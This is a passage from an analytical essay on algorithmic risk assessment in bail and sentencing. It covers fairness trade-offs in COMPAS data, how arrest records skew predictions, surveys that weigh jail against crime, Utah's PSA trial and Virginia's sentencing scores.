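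The other version comes from Kleinberg and several coauthors, in a different paper from the New York study. They argue that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain but not what causes rain, because carrying the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem that works like the umbrella decision, and that officials could test handwritten rules if they wanted to.

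Bail resembles the umbrella problem only if the court has no options besides jail and release. To choose between jail and a court-date reminder, the court also has to know how much the reminder would help.

The measurement objection is strong against a developer who claims to predict danger, but it is a weaker reason to prefer judges, because a judge who reads a defendant's file sees the same arrests. Nobody has a better record against which to check the judge's own idea of danger. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. In other fields, one alternative they favor is a lottery among qualified people, but they doubt that it would suit bail.

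Their argument does establish a duty to show that a score's target is close enough to the aim for the way a court uses the score. A score that predicts missed hearings may be good enough for deciding whom to send a text reminder, since an unneeded message does almost no harm. Using the same score to jail someone as a flight risk would require much better evidence.

### Fairness as a limit on the pursuit of safety

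The choice of outcome also affects a long dispute about race. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants higher risk about twice as often as white ones. Some researchers responded with mathematical definitions of fairness, and others asked what trade-offs satisfying them would require.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat the decision to detain as an optimization problem with a constraint. The court maximizes the number of violent crimes prevented, minus *c* for each person detained, where *c* is the relative harm of a detention. Its rule must also satisfy some definition of fairness.

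Without a fairness constraint, the best rule uses one threshold for everyone, because detaining a person whose risk is *p* adds *p* − *c* to the total on average, whatever the person's race. Suppose a court instead detains Black defendants at a risk of 20% and white defendants at 10%. A Black defendant with an 18% risk is released, and a white defendant with a 12% risk is detained. If they traded places, the jail would hold the same number of people and the expected number of violent crimes would fall by 0.06. Any rule with two thresholds can be improved by trades like this.

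But if courts use a single risk threshold, they will usually detain different shares of each racial group. This can happen even if the groups have the same average risk. If risk is more spread out in one group, more of its members may be above the threshold.

To measure how much fairness requirements reduce public safety, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained their own model without race as an input and counted an arrest for a violent offense within two years as a violent crime. Every rule they compared detained 30% of the defendants. The table compares the results for three definitions of fairness with those for a single threshold.

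| What the court must equalize across races | Share of detainees a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rate among people who would not commit a violent crime (predictive equality) | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions (conditional statistical parity) | 10% | 4% |

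The single threshold, however, detained Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white ones, 40% compared with 18%. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't say which policy is best overall, but they point out that American courts would probably apply their strictest constitutional test to thresholds that differ by race.

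Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that a single threshold doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A dishonest designer uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. These scores are calibrated for both races. With a threshold of 30%, the court jails some Black defendants and no white ones, because the designer ignored the information that would have identified high-risk white defendants. They know of no evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but carelessness could have a similar effect.

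The 9% figure counts violent arrests over two years, but detention before trial typically lasts much less than that. In New York City, the average stay was about two months. Jailing someone until trial does not prevent an assault 18 months later. The percentages are therefore better read as a measure of how much each constraint worsens the choice of whom to detain than as a forecast of crime.

### How much of the cost is real

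All these estimates treat arrests as a measure of crime. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, had already complained that people in the debate equate a model's accuracy with its effect on public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply this complaint to the loss of accuracy attributed to fairness constraints. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, a model trained on arrests overstates the danger from Black defendants relative to white ones. A fairness constraint that moves decisions the other way will look less accurate when researchers check it against arrests, but it might lose no accuracy if they could check it against actual crime.

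Suppose police arrest 60% of the offenders in group A and 40% of those in group B, and never arrest anyone innocent. To even out its detention rates, a court releases a person from group A with a 30% risk of arrest and detains someone from group B instead. The released person's real risk of offending is 50%, since 60% of 50% is 30%. The effect on crime depends on how likely the person detained instead was to offend.

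| Arrest risk of the person from group B | Real risk of that person | Added crime according to arrest records | Real added crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 60% | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 12% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the exchange makes the public safer, although the arrest records show a loss. In the second, the recorded loss is entirely an artifact of policing. In the third, the loss is real and slightly larger than the records show. A court that keeps making such exchanges will start with people near the threshold, and some of these early exchanges may not reduce public safety, but later ones will if the constraint requires enough of them.

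Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept a condition of this kind. They say the constraint doesn't reduce safety if it corrects by no more than about the amount of skew in the arrest data, and they allow that it could overcorrect. A rule that equalizes detention rates isn't designed to meet this condition, because it makes the rates equal whether or not that cancels the skew in arrests. Someone who knew that the arrest rates were 60% and 40% would do better to convert each person's arrest risk into a real risk and then apply one threshold.

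Nobody knows those rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai remark that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. That undermines the 9% estimate, but it also prevents anyone from showing that the true figure is zero.

There is some indirect evidence on whether arrests for violence are skewed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent arrests partly because they expected them to be less skewed, citing research that the racial mix of people arrested for violence is in line with what victims report and what people say about their own offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer with studies in which Black people do not commit more violent crime once researchers account for poverty, neighborhood crime rates and policing. But those studies don't show that arrest records are skewed. If poverty leads to more violence in one group, arrest records could reflect that violence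 accurately, and race would still explain nothing once researchers accounted for poverty. Showing that the records are skewed requires comparing arrests with offenses. The drug figures come closer to making that comparison, but they don't cover violent crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's experiment doesn't settle how much is lost by making a model more equal, either. They adjusted a standard model until it labeled nearly equal shares of Black and other defendants as high risk. The number of people labeled high risk who had no new arrest fell from 90 to 3, while the number labeled low risk who did have one rose from 231 to 421. The adjusted model therefore labeled 277 fewer people as high risk, and 190 of those 277 people had a new arrest. Because the model became much more lenient as well as more equal, the figures combine the effects of both changes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided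 this problem by keeping the detention rate at 30% under every rule they compared.

A different argument in the same article is more persuasive for tools already in use. Computer scientists have found that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data while differing in how they treat racial groups. A court may then be able to switch to a model with a smaller disparity without losing accuracy. This is consistent with the case for a single threshold, which assumes that the court already has the best available estimate of each person's risk. Real tools don't meet that assumption. For example, the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained in Broward County was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Once a court has the best model its data allow, it can no longer reduce the disparity without losing accuracy.

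Wherever the real risks would put different shares of two groups above a common threshold, a court must choose between equal detention rates and preventing as much violence as it can with the same number of people in jail. Even a perfect record of every crime would not remove this trade-off, though better records would change how much of one goal the court has to give up for the other.

On present evidence, the artifact is probably largest for tools that predict any arrest, including drug arrests, and smaller for violent arrests, which the Broward County estimates are based on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that drug arrests are so skewed that nobody should use them to predict reoffending. By leaving them out of the outcome variable, a developer could remove some of the false difference between groups without setting different thresholds by race. This would also bring the target closer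 to the harm that a bail court is supposed to prevent.

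## What a detention costs, and what it costs when it prevents nothing

Even a court with a perfect record of every violent crime would have to decide how the harm of jailing someone compares with the harm of a crime. People have proposed enormously different ratios.

### Ratios in use

The best-known ratio comes from William Blackstone, an English jurist who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. With C_FP = 10 and C_FN = 1, the threshold is 10/11, so a court should convict only if it is at least 91% sure of guilt. A bail judge who used the same ratio would release all 1,000 defendants in the earlier example, because the highest risk among them was 60%.

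Blackstone was writing about trials, though, and his ratio counts only mistakes as harms. That makes sense if guilty people deserve their punishment, but it is much harder to defend at bail, before the court has established guilt.

The criminologist Richard Berk, by contrast, gave more weight to false negatives than to false positives. He and his colleagues used more than 60,000 cases from Philadelphia's probation and parole department to forecast who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, and their model took into account how bad each kind of error would be. In related forecasts, Berk counted one false negative as about as bad as 20 false positives. That ratio puts the threshold at 1/21, or a little under 5%. A bail court that adopted this threshold would jail all 1,000 defendants.

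Blackstone's and Berk's ratios differ by a factor of 200, but the consequences of a false positive also differ between the two cases. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US federal agency, the Philadelphia department agreed to create a unit that would give high-risk people closer supervision and more services. Mistakenly sending someone to extra appointments does much less harm than mistakenly jailing them. A court that wanted to use Berk's forecasts for bail would therefore need a new ratio, even if the forecasts were just as accurate.

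Police in Durham, in the north of England, chose how much weight to give each kind of mistake in the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which supports decisions about people in police custody. HART predicts whether a suspect will commit a serious offense, a lesser offense or no offense in the next two years. With three forecasts and three outcomes, there are six possible mistakes, each with its own weight, so no single threshold describes the tool. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, says the worst mistake is a low forecast for someone who turns out to be high risk. The developers report that HART avoids this mistake 98% of the time, although its overall accuracy in an independent test was only about 63%.

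The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, since a tool that labeled everyone high risk would avoid the worst mistake every time. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reports that HART is deliberately designed to make medium and high forecasts more likely, to err on the side of caution. This is caution about crime, and a force that was cautious about restricting people's liberty would have designed the tool to favor lower forecasts.

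### A survey that compares jail with crime

All these ratios came from someone's judgment about how bad the mistakes are. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure the harm of jail by asking people to compare it with the harm of crime.

Megan Stevenson described the survey on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and what would be hard about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two. A respondent who preferred a month in jail to being burgled, for example, next chose between a year in jail and being burgled. Finally, respondents stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

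Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine both harms happening to themselves. They worried that if they asked about a stranger called George facing a month in jail, respondents would assume he had probably done something wrong and care less about his suffering. They also avoided the common method of asking what people would pay to prevent a crime, which, like Posner's standard of wealth, gives more weight to the rich than to the poor.

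The last column below shows how many crimes a 30-day detention would have to prevent to do as much good as harm.

| Crime | Jail time that the median respondent found equally bad | Crimes that 30 days in jail must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day | 30 |
| Robbery | 3 days | 10 |
| Serious assault | 1 month | 1 |

The answers were similar across race, gender and social class. Mayson and Stevenson write in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal, that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that this group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's. The same was true of people with experience of crime.

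If these figures are right, hardly any defendant is dangerous enough to jail. In data on one common risk assessment tool, 2.5% of the people in the highest risk group had a new arrest for violence within a month. A court that jailed 200 of them for a month would prevent about five violent crimes. By the median answer, a month in jail does as much harm as a serious assault, so the court would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

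Some crimes never lead to an arrest, so the true rate of violence is probably higher than 2.5%. But even if police made an arrest for only one violent crime in four, the 200 detentions would prevent 20 crimes and still do ten times as much harm as good.

The figures for burglary and robbery are less certain because they depend on the assumption that 30 days in jail are 30 times as bad as one. The first night may be the most frightening, and a person may not lose their job until the second week. The comparison with assault doesn't need this assumption, since respondents considered a whole month. It is also more relevant for a court that wants to prevent violence.

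A more serious limit is that the survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, a University of Pennsylvania law school summary of the article, explains that nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. If a murder is as bad as 40 years (480 months) in jail, a court could justify jailing someone for a month if their chance of killing somebody in that month was just over 0.2%. The conclusion that almost nobody is dangerous enough to jail therefore depends on how many defendants pose even a small risk of killing, and on whether anyone can identify them.

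Bambauer and Roth (2021) applied nearly the same method to punishment. They asked how much prison time people would endure to avoid being the victim of a crime, and their first results suggest that some crimes routinely lead to sentences grossly out of proportion to the harm.

### Harms beyond the days in jail

Stevenson and Mayson compared only the harm to the person in jail with the harm to the victim. They expected other harms and expenses, such as fear in the community and public spending, to fall on both sides of the comparison. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) sorts the harms and expenses of detention into five groups: lost freedom, wrongful convictions, later consequences for the defendant, effects on other people, and the cost of running jails.

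Wrongful convictions are an unusual harm of detention because they damage the court's own later work. A defendant held in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for trial. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, warn that this may lead innocent people to plead guilty.

*Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) measured the effect of detention in Philadelphia by comparing defendants who came before stricter and more lenient magistrates, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges in New York. Detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13%. The increase came from guilty pleas by defendants who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

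Some of those defendants were guilty, since prosecutors also drop charges against guilty people. Still, jailing the woman accused of stealing tools makes her more likely to plead guilty, whether or not she took them. Respondents who imagined a week in jail may not have thought of that. If they didn't, the survey understates the harm.

### The presumption of innocence as a limit

Some people would reject this way of reasoning. They would say that a court may not jail any of ten people for a month, even if jailing them all would prevent one armed robbery. On this view, the state may punish people for what they have done, but may never lock up a responsible adult only because of what that person might do. People who hold this view treat the presumption of innocence as a constraint that no amount of prevented crime can outweigh.

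American law does not take this view. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. The Court classed such detention as regulation rather than punishment. Stevenson and Mayson read the decision as a cost-benefit test, which they say they apply without endorsing.

They reply that democratic governments lock people up to prevent harm in many other settings, including quarantine and the civil commitment of people with mental illness, and that it is hard to imagine a government working without such powers. This shows that the absolute rule would change a great deal of existing practice, but not that the rule is wrong. Quarantine is also a poor comparison, because someone with an infectious disease can pass it on without choosing to, while a defendant who might commit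 a robbery can still decide not to.

Suppose a defendant has told several people that he will kill his former partner as soon as he gets out, and has already tried once. The absolute rule would release him because a jury hasn't yet convicted him of anything, and that would be very hard to defend to her. A new charge for the threat may not help, since he would be presumed innocent of that too.

Stevenson and Mayson use the presumption of innocence differently. They argue that because the court may not punish anyone before trial, it may not count a defendant's suffering for less than a victim's. The presumption then limits the weights in the objective function, though not the decisions. They suspect that judges and the public do discount defendants' suffering, perhaps because they assume that defendants are guilty, and perhaps because defendants are disproportionately poor and Black. But Stevenson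 and Mayson admit that counting it in full sometimes seems unjust, such as when there is credible evidence that the defendant has threatened a particular person.

Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, describe a bail system's goal as getting people to court and protecting the public, subject to a limit on unnecessary detention. They connect this limit to the presumption of innocence. But the presumption also protects defendants who would have caused harm if released, and a limit on unnecessary detention does not.

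A legislature could set a limit that covers everyone. Mayson and Stevenson want laws to specify what kind of harm can justify jailing someone and how likely that harm must be within a given period. They also want laws to rule out jail wherever a milder measure would reduce the risk enough. They know of no statute or court that has set a numerical probability for a defined period. Under such a law, a judge could no longer justify jailing a low-risk person by pointing to the benefits for everyone else, though the law would fall short of an absolute ban.

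In most cases, it matters less than it seems whether a court treats the harm of jail as a limit on detention or weighs it against the benefits. The survey suggests that a court that gave that harm full weight would release nearly everyone it now holds as dangerous, even without a limit. The two approaches would still lead to different decisions about the man who has promised to kill.

### Four types of defendant

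So far, every formula has assumed that detention prevents the crime. Besides failing for cash bail, that assumption can fail for jail, since people can lose their homes or jobs there and be more likely to offend once they get out. *Triage Score* sets out a way to take this into account, which Imai and colleagues illustrate with their data from Utah. They sort defendants by what would happen after each of two decisions, release without cash bail or release only on payment of it:

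- A *safe* defendant would have no new arrest either way.
- A *preventable* defendant would have a new arrest only if released without bail.
- A *backlash* defendant would have a new arrest only if the judge imposed bail.
- A *hopeless* defendant would have a new arrest either way.

Some evidence suggests that the backlash type exists. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), a study of people booked into Kentucky jails, cites earlier findings that people held for more than three days were more likely to miss court and be arrested again. The earlier data recorded time in jail only roughly, and people held longer may have differed in other ways.

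An ordinary risk score combines the preventable and hopeless types, because defendants of both types would be arrested again if released. A triage score instead gives the probability that a defendant belongs to each of the four types. The court also needs a value for each decision about each type. Imai and colleagues use counterfactual utilities, which depend both on what happened and on what would have happened under the other decision.

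Suppose imposing bail costs 0.2 and a new arrest costs 1, whether it follows release or bail. The court then adds a further cost of 0.1, which the researchers call regret, whenever the other decision would have ended without an arrest.

| Type | Value of release | Value of bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Preventable | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Backlash | 0 | −1.3 |
| Hopeless | −1.0 | −1.2 |

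Bail for a safe defendant, for example, costs 0.2 for the bail itself and 0.1 for regret, because release would have gone well too.

Now take two defendants who each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released. The first has a 40% chance of being preventable and a 60% chance of being safe:

- Bail: 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.26
- Release: 0.4 × (−1.1) + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.50

The court should impose bail. The second defendant has a 40% chance of being hopeless and a 60% chance of being safe:

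- Bail: 0.4 × (−1.2) + 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.66
- Release: 0.4 × (−1.0) + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.46

This time the court should release the defendant, since bail would add to the harm without preventing anything. A judge with only a risk score would see 40% for both defendants and have no reason to treat them differently.

### Why the costs have to add up

Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because a judge either imposes bail or doesn't, and we see only what happens after that decision. Suppose the data show that 40% of a group would be arrested again if released, and 40% would be if bail were imposed. The group could be 40% hopeless and 60% safe, in which case bail doesn't affect whether anyone is arrested again. It could also be 40% preventable, 40% backlash and 20% safe, in which case bail prevents many crimes and causes just as many others. Researchers couldn't tell which is true from arrest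 data, however much they collected.

Imai and colleagues get around this by requiring the values to be additive. Each value is the sum of one part that depends only on the real outcome and another that depends only on what would have happened otherwise. With the values in the table, release comes to −0.46 for both possible groups and bail to −0.66, so the court doesn't need to know which group it has. It needs only two rates, the risk of a new arrest after release, *p*₀, and the risk after bail, *p*₁:

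value of release = −*p*₀ − 0.1 × (1 − *p*₁)

value of bail = −0.2 − *p*₁ − 0.1 × (1 − *p*₀)

Bail has the higher value when it reduces the risk by more than about 18 percentage points, which is when 1.1 × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) is more than 0.2.

Suppose the woman accused of stealing tools has a 30% risk if the judge releases her. If the judge sets bail, she can't pay at first, spends two weeks in jail, loses her job and then goes home with a 20% risk. Bail would reduce her risk by only 10 percentage points, so the court should release her. The risk-score version of the formula leaves out arrests after bail. With the same cost of bail and the same regret, its threshold is about 27%. Her 30% risk is above that threshold, so a court using this version would set bail.

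Additivity rules out a special penalty for bail that makes no difference to what the defendant does, because the court would have to know that the outcome was the same either way. A legislator who thinks that restricting someone's liberty to no effect is a distinct wrong, beyond the ordinary burden of bail, cannot express this in an additive formula. But Imai and colleagues cite a proof that without additivity the expected value can't be estimated from such data.

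The additive form also explains the odd −0.1 for releasing a safe defendant. The formula counts regret for the good result that bail would have had, and it can't remove that regret when release also turned out well. It is hard to see why a judge should regret a release that went well just because bail would have gone well too.

With the costs in the table, regret makes bail easier to justify, even though it is supposed to discourage needless bail. To be justified, bail would have to reduce the risk by 20 points with no regret, 18 at a regret of 0.1 and 10 at a regret of 1. This happens because the court also regrets releasing people whose crimes bail would have prevented. A court could therefore make its system harsher with a setting it meant to protect defendants. In the risk-score version, only needless bail causes regret, so raising regret from 0 to 1 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%.

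When the judge has only two options, as here, any additive formula with regret is equivalent to one with ordinary costs alone. Regret adds something new only when there are more options. With Utah's four options and a yes-or-no outcome, there are 16 types of defendant and 64 values to set, unless additivity reduces that number.

### The Utah trial

The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the PSA and its recommendation, and defendants had no way of knowing whether the judge had seen them. To estimate what would have happened if a judge had decided differently, the researchers had to assume that nothing outside their data influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's later behavior. That assumption is more believable here than it would be in New York, because the researchers had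 the same files the judges worked from. The researchers used a language model to turn the officers' written statements into numbers they could adjust for.

Judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When they did not see its recommendations, they released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail, and in 52.7% of all cases they imposed cash bail where the PSA would have recommended release. When they did see them, they released 23.6% without cash bail. Seeing the recommendations therefore made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still rejected most recommendations to release.

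Cash bail did not reliably prevent crime. Judges deciding without the PSA imposed bail on some defendants for whom the PSA recommended against it. Of these defendants, 14.0% were arrested again within two years.

Whether the PSA improved decisions depends on the values in the formula. Imai and colleagues varied the costs assigned to bail and to a new arrest after bail from 0 to 1, and tried regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For each combination, they tested whether decisions made with the PSA were clearly better, clearly worse or neither. They repeated this for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests.

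The PSA looked better when bail was assigned a higher cost, as one would expect, because it led judges to impose less bail. Raising the regret from 0 to 0.1 also tended to favor the PSA, but the effect weakened at higher levels. A higher cost for crimes after bail generally favored it too, except for violent arrests with regret set to 0, where it made the PSA look worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of a trial in Wisconsin, found that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime counted as very costly.

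The researchers also calculated the best simple rule for each set of values. Under some values, that rule imposed less cash bail than the judges did, and under others it imposed more. For missed court dates, with a regret of 0.1, the best rule imposed much less bail when missed dates after bail were also counted as a loss, even though the loss assigned to bail itself stayed the same.

### Choosing the values

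Imai and colleagues leave it to decision-makers to set the values, and they don't build a triage score for any real court. Someone still has to choose the outcome, the cost of bail, the cost of a crime after each decision and the amount of regret. To leave fewer numbers to set, they added a rule that ties the regrets to the costs of crime, but this rule also produces the regret over releasing safe defendants.

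The researchers tried a range of values for the harm of imposing bail, the highest equal to the harm of one new arrest. Stevenson and Mayson's survey suggests that this range may be too narrow. Suppose one in ten people given cash bail can't pay and spends ten extra days in jail. That averages one extra day in jail per bail decision, and the median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary. If the typical new arrest is for something less serious than burglary, the average bail decision does more harm than the researchers' highest value.

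The average also doesn't show who is harmed most. A defendant who pays bail the same afternoon loses some money, while one who can't pay may lose a job and a home. The method allows different values for each person, but the main analysis uses the same values for everyone. A court that used the average would underestimate the harm to the poorest defendants, who are the most likely to be jailed under cash bail.

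The regret term also reopens the question of whether it matters to a detained defendant what they would have done if released. A safe defendant and a preventable one who can't pay spend the same days in the same jail. If the presumption of innocence requires the court to give full weight to both, it has to count the harm of those days equally for each. Regret can then only measure something else, such as the waste of jailing someone unnecessarily, and a court would have to explain why that waste should be counted separately.

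## Sentencing, where the aims conflict

A sentencing judge may punish, and so has aims that a bail judge does not. Desert means punishing offenders as severely as their crime and their blame for it warrant, and no more. Deterrence means discouraging crime through the threat of punishment. Incapacitation means holding offenders where they can't harm the public, and rehabilitation means changing them so that they stop offending.

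Retributivists think punishment is justified because the offender deserves it. Utilitarians judge a punishment by its effects on everyone's welfare, so they care mostly about the crimes it will prevent. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) connects this disagreement to prediction. It quotes Richard Berk and a coauthor, who wrote that if shoe size helps to predict reoffending, a tool can use it, and the reason it works is immaterial. That makes sense if a sentence is only a way to prevent crime. A retributivist would find it absurd, because shoe size has no bearing on what sentence someone deserves.

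### A 19-year-old burglar

Suppose a 19-year-old with one earlier conviction breaks into an empty house and steals a laptop. A judge who cared only about what offenders deserve would give him a shorter sentence than an older burglar. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, trace the legal basis for this. The US Supreme Court has barred the death penalty and mandatory life without parole for offenders under 18, partly because young people are less to blame. The burglar is too old for those rulings, but people don't stop being impulsive at 18, and many state sentencing laws allow leniency for young adults.

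A judge who cared only about incapacitation would give a longer sentence to a young burglar who is impulsive, easily influenced by his friends, and has no career or family to lose, because these facts make him more likely to burgle again. They are also reasons to blame him less. A long sentence would do little to deter him if he doesn't think about sentences before he acts, though it might still deter other people. A judge aiming at rehabilitation may prefer a program outside prison, since young people are more likely to reform.

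Risk assessment tools count youth only as a danger. Stevenson and Slobogin found that age alone explains almost 60% of the variation in the violence score of COMPAS, the tool an offender unsuccessfully challenged in the Loomis case. Criminal history, gender and race each explain much less. The Equal Justice Initiative quotes Stevenson as saying that people get the label "high risk" for violence "largely because they're 19 years old".

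A judge may also read "high risk" as a comment on the offender's character. Youth, which raises the risk score, would then increase the blame that it ought to reduce. Stevenson and Slobogin compare this to *Huckaby v. Florida*, a murder case in which the trial court accepted the defendant's mental illness as a reason for mercy but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so gruesome. Florida's Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had caused the gruesomeness. Stevenson and Slobogin want tools to disclose which facts contributed most to each score, so that a judge can see when the main one is age. The judge would still need a way to combine lower blame with higher risk.

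### Adding the aims together

To compare three ways of doing this, suppose a 40-year-old with the same record commits an identical burglary. Say the younger man deserves 12 months in prison and the older one 18. Each month in prison prevents an average of 0.04 crimes by the younger man and 0.01 by the older one. These figures are invented and leave out deterrence and rehabilitation.

A court could use a weighted sum, which puts both aims into one formula:

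loss = *k* × (*t* − *d*)² − *r* × *t*

Here *t* is the sentence in months, *d* is the deserved sentence, and *r* is the number of crimes that each month in prison prevents. The weight *k* sets how bad it is to depart from the deserved sentence, and squaring the difference makes large departures much worse than small ones. The loss is lowest when

*t* = *d* + *r* / (2*k*)

If *k* is 0.0025, a sentence ten months away from the deserved one is as bad as a quarter of a crime. The younger man gets 12 + 8 = 20 months and the older man gets 18 + 2 = 20 months. At other values of *k*, their sentences differ.

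| A ten-month departure from desert is as bad as | 19-year-old | 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Half a crime | 16 months | 19 months |
| A quarter of a crime | 20 months | 20 months |
| An eighth of a crime | 28 months | 22 months |

The weight therefore affects both how long the sentences are and which man gets the longer one.

The main objection to the formula is that nobody can say how to set *k*, the rate that converts undeserved months into crimes, because desert and safety have no common unit. A defender can reply that any sentence a judge chooses implies some rate.

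That reply assumes that the judge was measuring something. Suppose a judge finds 16 months and 28 months equally defensible for the younger man, and still can't choose after learning that the man would serve the 28 months in a prison closer to his family. If the two sentences had been exactly equal on a single scale, that small improvement should have made the judge prefer 28 months. The judge seems to be making a rough comparison, which may be good enough to rule out five years for a laptop but can't supply a value for *k*.

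Retributivists also object that enough prevented crime can justify almost any sentence. If the younger man would commit a crime every five months, *r* is 0.2, and the formula with *k* at 0.0025 gives him 52 months.

### Ranking the aims

A court could avoid setting exchange rates between the aims by ranking them strictly. It would satisfy the higher aim as fully as possible and consider the lower one only to break ties. If desert comes first, the burglars get 12 and 18 months, and their risk makes no difference. If safety comes first, both get the longest sentence the law allows, because every extra month prevents at least some crime.

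Strict priority is a problem because the lower aim almost never counts, however much is at stake. Suppose the younger man is taking a prison course that would halve his chance of reoffending, but it ends a week after his 12 months are up. A court that ranks desert first has to release him before he finishes the course.

Supporters of limiting retributivism avoid this by denying that desert is so exact. They think some sentences are clearly too harsh for a crime and others clearly too lenient, but a range in between is acceptable. Other aims, including safety, can then decide the sentence within that range. *Assessing Risk*, an article on sentencing in Virginia, notes that courts using risk assessment at sentencing have generally followed this theory. In the language of objective functions, the court maximizes safety subject to the constraint of desert.

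Suppose a burglary like this one deserves 12 to 24 months. If the court gives high-risk offenders the top of the range and low-risk offenders the bottom, the 19-year-old gets 24 months and the 40-year-old gets 12, so the man who is less to blame serves twice as long. Lowering the younger man's range by six months because of his age doesn't fix this, since he still gets 18 months, more than the older man.

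The objection to limiting retributivism is that two equally blameworthy people can get very different sentences, because blame has no effect inside the range. Retributivists usually think that equally serious crimes deserve equal punishment. A narrower range reduces the disparity, but a range of a single month would in effect give desert strict priority. Someone also has to decide where the range starts and ends.

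The range prevents the 52-month sentence, which is an advantage over the weighted sum. A legislature could also let risk shorten sentences but never lengthen them. Virginia tried this with its tool for nonviolent offenders.

### Virginia's risk scores

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk assessment tool to choose them and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

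*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the tool worked. It predicted whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison as an adult added only 9. If an offender scored below a cutoff, a checked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment". Judges could ignore the recommendation. The tool covered only drug, larceny and fraud convictions, so the burglar would not have received a score.

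To see whether judges paid attention, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just above the cutoff with otherwise similar offenders just below it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Even so, judges followed the recommendation for an alternative in only 44% of cases.

The researchers measured the overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for ineligible ones over the same years. The share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison did not measurably change. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest predicted risk but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated an unchecked box as a reason to be harsher, although the legislature had wanted risk scores to shorten sentences.

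If judges were now locking up riskier people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which covers about 65,000 cases, shows no fall. The share of eligible offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Counting the three years from release gives a clearer rise of 1.6 points, but new felony charges show no clear change.

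Near the cutoff, the researchers found no sign that prison makes people more likely to offend later. Such an effect was a possible explanation because it would cancel out the crimes prison prevents in the meantime. Offenders just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven.

The scores also contained little information. On the summary measure used for the pretrial tools, where 0.5 is a coin toss, they reached 0.58. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of sentencing tools in which larger studies found values from 0.57 to 0.75, so Virginia's tool was near the bottom of that range. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.59. They point out that the tool covered a fairly uniform group of low-level offenders, who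 are hard to tell apart.

### Leniency toward the young

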